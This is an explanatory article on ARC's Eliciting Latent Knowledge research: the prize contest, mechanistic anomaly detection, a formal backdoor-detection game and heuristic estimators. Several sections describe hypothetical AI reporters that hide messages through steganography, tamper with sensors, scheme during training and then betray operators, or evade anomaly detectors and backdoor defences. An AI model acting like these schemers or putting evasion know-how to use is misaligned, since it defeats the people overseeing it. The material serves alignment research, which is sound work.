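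The last proposal is to look for hidden tampering by checking whether a slightly different series of actions would have made the camera show something impossible. If so, people would know that the original series was suspicious. In the counterexample, the AI system first computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that changes if any of them changes. It then installs a device that shuts itself off if the actions do not match the code. Any small change to the actions would then prevent the tampering entirely, so no slightly different series would expose it.

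### The rules of the prize

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then offered the public $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies received before 15 February 2022. In the report, any counterexample defeated a strategy, but a contest entry with a counterexample could still win if the breaker had to describe something new about the test case to defeat it. Meeting this standard earned at least $5,000. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

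ARC turned the known counterexamples into a list of features, and an entry had to work in a world that had all of them or argue that they could not occur together. The list included a large predictor with a short description, a person's belief that can be predicted before the truth can, and tampering that no later action could reveal. If ARC posted another counterexample in the comments, later entries had to deal with that too.

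ARC also told entrants that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that it expected a solution to need a loss that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. It advised them to think of cases in which a model does exactly what the loss rewards. It did not intend to pay only for novelty, since a major purpose of the contest was to help people learn the problem well enough to contribute. Four people who had already made proposals received retroactive prizes: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000).

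### What the contest produced

The first round covered entries received before 14 January. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight people. The published awards total $70,000, but the list names only seven people. Jacob Hilton appears twice, once alone and once with Holly Mandel, which may explain the difference. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

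ARC received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC wrote that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to it, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. It said it had underestimated how much the entries would converge. The entrants all started from the same report, so the convergence is only weak evidence that few other ideas exist.

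A prize is also an imprecise sign of a proposal's merit. ARC acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and made mistakes that it did not have time to correct.

### A reporter that is useful to another AI system

The most popular prize-winning idea relied on the direct translator's answers containing more information than the human simulator's, because they can differ between plans that lead to the same video. Simply rewarding varied answers doesn't work, because a bad reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary without being true. ARC gave the best proposals of this type only honourable mentions, because its earlier counterexamples already covered them.

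The stronger version rewards answers that *help* a second model. Usually, the second model has to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. If the second model has limited computing power, it should have difficulty using the random seeds. *ELK contest submission*, by Varma, Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, had the predictor itself rely on the reporter's output to make its predictions. A human simulator would then discard more of the predictor's knowledge of the world than a direct translator would, and the predictions should get worse.

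The first counterexample is steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A reporter could pass information to the second model through its choice of words, or by using a private code to answer questions that people cannot settle. ARC thought this was nearly always possible, so a proposal that failed this way got only an honourable mention. Many entrants therefore removed differences in wording or allowed only a few answers. They also required the answers to agree with one another, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately.

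To defeat these versions, the breaker supposed that a reporter could efficiently encode its message by choosing a fully consistent imaginary situation compatible with the video. For example, the reporter could use what is happening on the far side of the Moon, which has no bearing on any other answer. Excluding irrelevant questions would not solve the problem, because the video leaves much about the room undecided whenever tampering is possible. The reporter can use even its answer about whether anyone has tampered as part of the code. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this in general. It considered this a substantial new pessimistic assumption, so it awarded prizes to the proposals that the breaker could defeat only by making it.

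### A reporter that must be continuous

Marks is the only winner listed under the next idea. In one example, a robber tries ten times to put a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. Only the tenth is fast enough to fit between two frames, so the video doesn't show the screen going up. The direct translator's answers are much the same for the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened in both. The human simulator's answer is that the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

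A builder could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. The straightforward way to measure change in the world is by change in the predictor's activations. But the predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the activations and describes a very different world. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply between similar activations, and a human simulator's answers could easily be smoother.

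Requiring the predictor to represent the world more smoothly did not help. A small change in a ball's momentum can lead to an abrupt change in its position a few seconds later, so even an accurate description of the world contains jumps. The Alignment Research Center had not found or seen a definition of continuity that avoided these problems, though this does not prove that none exists.

The other prize-winning ideas failed in these ways:

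| Idea | Why it might favour the direct translator | What broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter may read | The simulator needs the video, while the translator needs earlier results | Sometimes fewer activations are enough to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compression can discard whatever reveals what a person will believe | The best compression might itself simulate a person and keep only that person's view of the possibilities |
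| Change the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check the other answers (Abram Demski) | Honest answers should remain plausible together | A reporter could watch for interference and, on finding it, simulate a person's answers about the altered case |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update should preserve honesty | A stronger predictor might start to predict in an entirely new way, for which simulating a person is simpler |
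| Let the predictor hand work to a system that reasons in human concepts | The system seems most useful if it receives an honest description | The predictor could describe an imaginary room whose computer runs whatever calculation it needs |

ARC was unsure whether the counterexample to compression was computationally feasible, and thought that the idea really did make a bad reporter's job harder.

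### What participants made of it

In a review of the post announcing the Alignment Research Center's report, one contest entrant wrote that most of the value had come from watching the builder–breaker method at work. Having to explain why a training strategy might produce a dishonest model had taught the reviewer why alignment is difficult. The contest also gave newcomers a concrete problem to share. People held weekend retreats on ELK, and in January and February 2022 it was one of the main topics AI safety researchers in Berkeley discussed. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite plausibly more than 500, but accepted that it might have reduced independent thinking.

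The same reviewer found ARC's case for the worst-case standard unconvincing. Ranking proposals by how much they reduced the chance of misalignment seemed more natural to the reviewer, and ARC had not said what would make it give up the worst case, such as evidence that very powerful AI was two years away. Many people were also unsure how ELK fitted into a larger plan. They asked questions such as whether solving it would solve alignment, and how anyone could have a superhuman predictor that had not already taken over. These opinions come from a few people who chose to write reviews, and are better evidence that the contest was useful for teaching than that the method finds good strategies.

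One prizewinner claimed to have a proposal with no known counterexample. The proposal reverses the usual direction by learning which internal states of the predictor go with each question and answer. To answer a new question, it chooses the answer that makes the observed state most likely. The prizewinner argued that going straight from the word "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond is simpler than first working out every situation in which a person would say "diamond". Christiano agreed that this looked more promising than the versions that steganography defeats. He thought a counterexample like the one about downstream variables would probably work, but he had not yet formalized it.

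Varma and Kumar's team claimed less, suggesting in a discussion of their proposal that a penalty on needlessly varied answers would deal with simple steganography but agreeing that it would not deal with the harder form. A later reviewer of the report wrote that, as far as they knew, ELK was still an open problem, and valued the contest partly for showing people how slow or fast progress in alignment can be. ARC meanwhile turned from penalties on reporters to explanations of why a model behaves as it does, and described formalising the presumption of independence as central to its approach to ELK.

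## Mechanistic anomaly detection as a new route to ELK

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stopped looking for a way to train an honest reporter and adopted a plan it calls mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the plan, which is joint work with Mark Xu. Researchers would start with situations in which people know that the diamond is safe and find out why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond there. They would then flag any new situation in which the model makes the same prediction for a different reason. Under earlier proposals, the human simulator could succeed by giving the answers that people would give, but MAD doesn't reward a model for doing that.

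The ELK report had already described studying the reasons behind a model's consistent predictions as its most promising approach, and over the following year ARC came to work almost entirely on this. ARC wrote that it had given up on the simple options it tried first, which avoided hard philosophical questions.

### The normal reason for a safe diamond

On the trusted data, the diamond always appears to stay in the vault because it really does. The model's predictions there follow a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond that looks consistent across several camera angles and hardly changes over time. ARC wants a mechanistic explanation that shows how this pattern arises from the weights and the input distribution, rather than one that points to engineers having trained the model to match reality. Such an explanation should exist, because the weights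 alone determine what the model computes.

Suppose the model works like a simulation of physics. The explanation π might be that cameras record light reflected from atoms and that the atoms in a diamond keep their arrangement, so each frame resembles the last. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but π no longer explains why, because the arrangement of atoms changed. The frames match because the robber built the fake to look like the diamond. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, π fails because they no longer record light reflected from the atoms.

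Christiano even considers a replica of the diamond that is perfect down to the atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances cannot move them, but here a huge disturbance happened to put everything back as it was. Christiano thinks that if a robber kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be reasonable to say the robber had not stolen it.

Given a function *f* (for example, whether the model predicts a safe-looking diamond), a trusted dataset *D* and a new input *x\**, the question is how much of the difference between *f*(*x\**) and the average of *f* on *D* comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*. This is different from asking whether *x\** looks unusual, since a model might process a strange input in the normal way or an ordinary input in a strange way. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman (2023) also explained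 why it is not enough to look for unusual activations. The simplest versions of this method treat every direction of change in the activations as equally important, though some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. They may also miss anomalies that are not linear functions of the activations. ARC hoped to find the features that explain good performance on *D*, such as the product of three activations, and check whether the same features account for the model's behaviour on *x\**.

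### Choosing among many reasons

A real network probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond is safe, and some tampering may have slipped into the trusted data. ARC's proposed algorithm allows for both. Suppose, for illustration, that among the trusted cases in which the diamond looks safe, nobody tried to steal it in 95%, a guard stopped a thief in 4.9%, and someone tampered with the sensors in 0.1%. The owner does not know which reasons are bad but is confident that the bad ones make up less than 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases then counts as plausibly good. Two sets qualify here, all three reasons together and the first two alone.

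The algorithm picks the set that explains the new input least well. If the diamond looks safe because of tampering, the first two reasons do not explain it, so the system raises an alarm. If a guard stopped a thief, both sets explain it and the plan passes. For more complicated explanations, ARC replaces the sets with sub-explanations, which keep some of the mechanisms in π and ignore others. Sub-explanations must be limited in form, because the test would be meaningless if they could pick out individual cases at will.

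Some false alarms would remain. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view, and the allowance for bad reasons is one in a billion, the system cannot distinguish any single mechanism from tampering. Christiano thought this was manageable because the owner could lower the allowance, or ask for plans whose reasons occur about as often as they normally do.

He thought a more serious problem was that people sometimes want an AI system to succeed for an unusual reason. If the trusted data contain no attempted robberies, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the anomaly detector flags both. He suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, for whatever reason, its safety makes the two readings agree, whereas if a robber fakes both readings, they agree because of the robber.

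The system would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for the sensors' agreement on the trusted data and for each sensor's reading on the new input, but for as little as possible of their agreement on the new input. In the tampering case, the explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor and leave out the robber as the cause of their agreement, so the agreement stays unexplained. In the clever defence case, the explanation has to include the defence to account for the readings, and the diamond's safety then explains why they agree. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

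MAD might also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Its good behaviour and its later betrayal would use the same parts of the network, but ARC hoped that different mechanisms would explain them. If MAD flagged a case, the operators could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. One reader worried that this would select for models that do not get flagged. ARC replied that a slow, trusted process, such as extensive human evaluation, would judge the flagged cases, and that a model that learned quickly would soon stop trying to betray its operators. That reply does not rule out a model that learns to avoid being flagged instead.

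### What success now required

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed three challenges: formally defining an explanation, efficiently finding explanations specific enough to distinguish real safety from tampering, and checking whether a particular output occurred because of a given explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third within six months, but could offer no simple reason to think the second was tractable.

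ARC was working on heuristic arguments to supply the definition. These arguments estimate a quantity by presuming independence until someone points out a relation. Christiano thought that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might also work.

Given a formal definition and a way to check explanations against it, finding an explanation becomes a search problem with a clear measure of success. The simplest hope was that explanations would be smaller than the models they explain. For example, an explanation of why a 175-billion-parameter language model associates "happy" with "smile" might need at most 175 billion parameters. People could not read an explanation that large, but a computer might learn it while training the model.

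ARC's counterexample to this hope was the game of life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern matters only if it often arises by chance, so a search that used as much computation as the simulation should find it too. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation is never harder than finding and running the model. It had no clear counterexample to this conjecture and no strong argument that it holds in the worst case.

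ARC argued that turning alignment into a well-posed search for explanations would be progress even if the search proved intractable, because much of the difficulty in alignment lies in defining what people want. This was its reply to the possible objection that it had merely moved the whole difficulty into the search. Failure would also be useful to know about, since it would probably mean that other attempts to understand neural networks faced the same obstacle. ARC's goal is easier than theirs in one respect, because its explanations don't have to make sense to people.

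The third challenge assumes that a computer can tell two distinct mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this through the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* and divides *aⁿ* by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Primes pass for every *a*, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. For example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560.

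Suppose someone who could check primality only with this test asked an AI system for a large prime with some further property. If the property were rare among primes and common among other numbers, the system might well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a model might predict smiling faces on camera both when people are happy and when someone has tampered with the camera, and contain nothing that could distinguish the two cases. It could then choose actions that disempower humanity without knowing, in any ordinary sense, that it was doing so.

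Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers, and ARC knew of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms could not be told apart. But it knew of no automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a better one, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. ARC guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

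If the claim is false, that would be "fatal" for MAD. The strategies in the ELK report would fail too, because gradient descent cannot teach a reporter a distinction that no efficient algorithm can make, even with perfect labels. ARC had some fallback ideas, such as making the sensors so robust that they could only be tampered with deliberately and then detecting the attempt, but it had not worked any of them out.

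### Counterexamples from readers

In comments on the 2022 post, readers looked for cases in which the explanation π would cover both the trusted data and a theft. One suggestion was a model whose version of object permanence only resembles the human one. It works on the trusted data, but a sophisticated robber exploits the difference. ARC was happy to assume that the model's concepts were arbitrarily strange. It replied that the algorithm needs only one plausibly good sub-explanation that doesn't cover the new case, even if others do. ARC asked for concrete details of what would be happening to the diamond, and tentatively thought that no such case exists.

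Another reader supposed that deceptive reasoning already influences the model's outputs on the trusted data, perhaps because the model has read ARC's post on anomaly detection. The deception would then be part of π. ARC was not sure that it understood the example but did not think it was a problem. Its algorithm can discard deceptive reasoning that accounts for a tiny share of the trusted behaviour, just as it discards a small amount of tampering. But if the model behaves well on the trusted data *because* it is scheming, no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave the scheming out, so the algorithm gives no protection.

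A third reader pointed out that a new cancer cure has no earlier successes to compare with. ARC answered that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, even if the patient *is* healthy for a new one. Distinguishing the two requires something like the two-sensor idea, and ARC was less confident in that idea than in its choice of research topic.

One reader called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone while the normal explanation still holds for its prediction, and those conditions contradict each other almost by definition. ARC replied that any step of the plan could fail, and that the plan rests on a substantive claim. If every small heuristic argument that explains the trusted behaviour also applies to a new input, then the model does not know that anything odd is happening there. ARC admitted that this claim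 was hard to assess before anyone had defined a heuristic argument. The builder–breaker game had worked because a breaker could describe a predictor and a bad reporter in some detail. For MAD, a breaker had no definition of an explanation to attack, so the lack of a counterexample was much weaker evidence for the plan.

### A game with an exact winning condition

One part of the problem did become precise. In 2022 Christiano had suggested backdoors as a clean test for MAD. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise, so two distinct mechanisms are present by construction. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the task of recognising a trigger into a formal game:

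1. An attacker who knows the defender's strategy chooses an input distribution *D* and an original function *f* from a class *F* of functions that output 0 or 1.
2. A trigger *x\** is drawn at random from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from *F*. It must differ from *f* at *x\**, and may differ on a random input from *D* with probability at most ε.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* and a random input, or *f\** and the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can obtain its outputs on further random inputs, and must accept or reject.

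The defender should accept in the first case and reject in the second, and wins automatically in the second case if the attacker broke the rules in choosing *f\**. The class *F* is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The trigger has to be random. An attacker who could choose it could take any two functions that nearly always agree and pick a point where they differ, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

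With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible confidence is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(*d*ε), where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and *d* is the VC dimension of *F*, the largest number of points on which functions in *F* can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender therefore almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. For neural networks, *d* is roughly the number of parameters.

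The defender can win by running the function on somewhat fewer than 1/ε random inputs and learning a new function from the results. The sample is small enough that it probably misses every point where *f* and *f\** differ, so the new function usually matches the original function's output on the given input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the received function's output. If ε is too large, the attacker can use *d* points on which every pattern of values is possible and change the value only at the trigger, so the defender can't detect the change from the other points.

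A defender with limited computing time does worse. Christiano and colleagues proved that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and that the reverse fails, at least in a theoretical setting where programs can consult a shared random function. They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody can efficiently defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. To make the backdoored version, the attacker removes the information about *x\** from the key and writes in the opposite output at *x\**. The attacker then scrambles both circuits so that a defender can learn nothing from them beyond their behaviour. The circuits differ on one input out of 2ⁿ, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better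 than guessing.

The paper's decision-tree result comes closest to what ARC wanted from MAD. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check the leaf's depth and reject the input if the leaf is very deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs reach a leaf 30 or more steps down. If the trigger reached a shallow leaf in both the original and backdoored trees, the two trees would also disagree on every input that matched the trigger on the few bits checked, which would make them differ too often. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this one, it exploits how the function computes its answer.

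They had few other examples. Looking for gates that receive unlikely combinations of inputs does not protect all Boolean formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor at a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight.

As in the builder–breaker game, the attacker knows the defender's strategy and responds to it, and the defence must work in the worst case. The formal game replaces the breaker's judgement about plausibility with a limit on ε and a probability of winning, so a proof could settle the outcome by showing either that one defence beats every attacker or that no efficient defence exists.

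The drawback is that it addresses a different question. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC acknowledged that a deceptive model would choose when to act by careful reasoning, not at random, and that training a new model could reproduce the deception. It thought the voting strategy probably worked by exploiting this flaw in the analogy. It called MAD an "informally-defined" detection problem that people could model as a game in various ways.

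The result on circuits has had more lasting influence. Christiano and colleagues noted that a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger, and suggested by analogy that access to the whole training process might help expose a deceptive model. ARC's 2026 plans include monitoring training for the same reason.

Others have tested cruder versions of MAD on real models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many internal features and scoring rules. Their detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers judged that high-stakes uses would probably need better detection and evaluation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) replaces the explanation with influence functions, which measure how far two examples depend on the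 same parameters of a model. This avoids defining an explanation, but leaves open whether examples with similar influence produce their outputs for the same reason in ARC's sense.

### Matolcsi's objections and MAD's status in 2026

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little more than a year and then explained why he had become sceptical in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) begins with safe distillation, an easier problem that ARC often studied. A slow, trusted model T can do a task, and a faster, smarter model U learns the same task but might be scheming. The detector has to notice when U departs from what T would do, and it can take no longer than U does. In this setting it is clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi could not see how to use T. If U is a strong chess program and T works through every possible continuation, he could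 not imagine finding parts of U that correspond to parts of T. If T also searches the web or consults people, an explanation of why the two agree would have to include facts about the outside world that nobody can derive from the weights.

In the general problem, his main worry was false alarms. For example, an AI system might use nanobots to defend the diamond against a robber's nanobots. He doubted that any definition could count this as the usual reason and still count tampering as unusual. He suspected that even a new type of drill would trigger an alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only from more outlandish events. He conceded that it was hard even to disagree meaningfully about this without anything close to a working algorithm.

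ARC's answer relied on tampering being fragile. Removing half of an honest system's actions may let a robber steal the diamond, but the cameras will still agree, whereas removing half of a tampering system's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this clever but only loosely connected to heuristic explanations. It might also fail if the system hired people to do the tampering, since hiring them is a single step. And if the robber were attacking the cameras, removing half of an honest defender's actions would leave some cameras unprotected, so the method would flag the defender. ARC acknowledged the last problem and had no solution.

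He also doubted that MAD would catch a schemer, a model that behaves well in training because doing so helps it gain power and later betrays people for the same reason. A narrow definition of the usual reason for the model's behavior would produce constant false alarms, while a broad one might treat the betrayal as normal. This is a more specific form of the readers' earlier objection about deception inside π, and ARC has not published a definition that would answer it.

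An ARC researcher who replied in the comments counted false positives among the objections that worried him most, and said that Christiano still thought all of them could be resolved. He defended the research on other grounds, arguing that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, and that MAD mattered as a proof of concept that ARC might revise. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid regularities that come from the outside world.

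By 2026 MAD was no longer essential to ARC's plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer, speaking for himself, listed it as an optional ingredient. He thought it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but that it still lacked a well-defined conjecture and serious evidence. "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work," he wrote, and he did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but they had mostly set MAD aside while they worked on why models achieve a low loss in the first place. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* sets out to propose conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

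## Formal properties required of a heuristic estimator

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a definition of an explanation, and ARC hoped heuristic arguments would supply one. Mathematicians already use such arguments when they cannot prove something but have good reason to expect a particular answer. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out what an algorithm that evaluates these arguments should do.

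### The presumption of independence

Suppose two events each have probability 0.5 and nobody knows how they are related. The probability that both happen could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The presumption of independence is the rule to multiply the two probabilities, giving an estimate of 0.25, until somebody points out a relation. The covariance of the events is the true probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities, so the presumption sets an unknown covariance to zero. If somebody shows that the covariance is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.35. Christiano and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that without information there is no more reason to guess a positive relation than a negative one. They credit it to the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in almost the same form in 2012.

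The main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability roughly 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N*. This number grows without limit, and presuming independence again gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, although nobody has proved that there are.

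The same reasoning applied to *x* and *x* + 1 also gives *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs and probability 1, but this is badly wrong. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A probability of 1 calculated this way allows for bad luck but not for a relation that nobody has noticed. For the twin primes, the known relations raise the estimate by only about 30%. If *x* is a prime greater than 2, then *x* + 2 is odd and so twice as likely to be prime, but accounting for divisibility by larger primes lowers that probability. Most number theorists would be astonished by a further large correction, but only a proof could rule one out.

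Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate can change many times, as Christiano and colleagues show with Fermat's last theorem. For *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ = *c*⁴, the presumption of independence first gives a 2.8% chance of a solution in positive whole numbers. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and noticing that multiples of a solution are also solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Allowing for the uneven spacing of fourth powers and their remainders on division by 5 then raises it to 2.2%. After a modest number of further checks, it falls to 0.01%.

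The revision is far larger for cubes. The first estimate gives probability 1 that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ has a solution, and predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The real reason is an algebraic formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Mathematicians showed that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

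### What a heuristic estimator is

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formal expression *Y* and a set Π of formal arguments and returns a number, written G(*Y* | Π), as its best estimate of *Y*. It always returns a number, even when Π is empty. It takes a set of arguments because no single heuristic argument is conclusive. One argument may give a reason to expect a high value and another a reason to expect a low one. The estimator has to combine the arguments it is given, but it does not look for arguments itself.

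Many poor programs fit this definition. One estimates a quantity as the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that anyone has proved. Suppose that *A* and *B* are each either 0 or 1, but so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The best provable bounds on *AB* are 0 and 1, so the program estimates 1/2, whereas the presumption of independence gives 1/4. The program also estimates 1/2 for *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the four estimates add up to 2.

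Random sampling also fits the definition, but Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that reasons from how a quantity is defined. They could not state this restriction formally. Banning randomness does not work, because a program could still run a circuit on a fixed list of random-looking inputs, which would explain the circuit's behavior no better than random sampling does. They therefore described the properties that a good estimator should have.

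| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | G(*c* \| Π) = *c* for every constant *c* |
| Linearity of expectation | G(*aX* + *bY* \| Π) = *a* G(*X* \| Π) + *b* G(*Y* \| Π) for constants *a* and *b* |
| Respect for proofs | If π proves that *X* ≥ 0, there is a matching heuristic argument π\* such that G(*X* \| Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π\* |
| Independence of irrelevant arguments (informal) | Adding an argument that has no bearing on *X* does not change G(*X* \| Π) |
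| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change the estimate |
| Presumption of independence (informal) | If Π gives no reason to think *X* and *Y* are related, G(*XY* \| Π) = G(*X* \| Π) × G(*Y* \| Π) |

Respect for proofs makes a heuristic estimator at least as powerful as a proof verifier. If π proves that a quantity lies between two bounds, the estimate must lie between them too, whatever other arguments Π contains. Together with linearity, this means that if two quantities are provably equal, some argument makes their estimates equal. The constant expectations requirement covers only numbers written out in full. The estimate for 2 must be 2, but the estimate for 2 × 2 need not be 4 until an argument carries out the multiplication.

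Two of the six properties are informal because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related. Whether an estimator satisfies them is therefore partly a matter of judgement. Christiano and colleagues did not claim that the six properties guarantee a reasonable estimator, but they knew of no estimator that satisfied all six.

The list does not require each new argument to improve the estimate. Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, and that the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that *A* = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has moved the estimate further from the true value.

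Christiano and colleagues also proposed testing estimators on examples. They would collect quantities, such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, for which mathematicians already have a convincing informal argument and would be very surprised by a large revision. An estimator passes an example if some formal version of the argument leads it to roughly the accepted number, and if no further arguments, even deliberately misleading ones, can move its estimate far from that number. A program could pass by storing the answers, so they planned to keep a large private set of examples for testing proposals. They guessed, from a random sample of Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, that they could find a convincing argument for more than 75% of the listed problems. They warned against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they could not check how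 often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

### Propagating means, covariances and cumulants

Christiano and colleagues chose arithmetic circuits as a simpler setting in which to look for an estimator. An arithmetic circuit takes input numbers and combines them step by step, adding or multiplying two earlier values each time. The task is to estimate its average output when the inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

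**Mean propagation** treats all the values in the circuit as independent. It goes through the circuit in order, adding the estimated means at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. For example, in the product (*z*₁ + *z*₂)(1 + *z*₂), where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are inputs, the factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates 0. This is wrong because both factors contain *z*₂. For the same reason, it estimates the mean of *z*₁² as 0, though the true mean is 1.

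**Covariance propagation** also keeps an estimate of the covariance between every pair of values. When it multiplies two values *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ with means μᵢ and μⱼ and covariance σᵢⱼ, it estimates the mean of the product as

μᵢμⱼ + σᵢⱼ,

the same calculation that gave 0.35 for the two events. In the example, *z*₂ has covariance 1 with itself, and adding 1 or *z*₁ to either copy does not change this. The covariance of the two factors is therefore 1, and the estimate becomes 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right.

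The method also needs the covariance between the new product and every other value *x*ₗ. That covariance depends on how three values vary together, which pairwise covariances do not determine. Covariance propagation assumes that the three are jointly normal (a bell curve in several dimensions), which gives σᵢₗμⱼ + μᵢσⱼₗ. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is a natural default, because assuming normality adds the least structure beyond the given covariances.

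Covariance propagation underestimates the mean of *z*⁶. It correctly estimates that *z*² has mean 1 and variance 2, and that *z*⁴ has mean 3. It then estimates the covariance of *z*⁴ and *z*² as 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the mean of their product as 3 × 1 + 4 = 7. The true mean is 15. The missing 8 comes from a three-way correlation that the normal assumption sets to zero.

**Cumulant propagation** keeps track of such relations. The first cumulants are the mean and the covariance. The third joint cumulant of *X*, *Y* and *Z* is the average of (*X* − μ_X)(*Y* − μ_Y)(*Z* − μ_Z), and higher ones measure relations among larger groups. A joint cumulant is zero whenever the group splits into two independent parts, so presuming independence means taking every joint cumulant to be zero until someone shows otherwise. The third cumulant of *z*² is 8, and including it corrects the estimate from 7 to 15.

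A circuit with *n* steps has about *n*² covariances and far more higher cumulants, so computing them all soon becomes impractical. An argument π can reduce this work by listing the pairs or groups of values that matter, and the algorithm treats the rest as unrelated.

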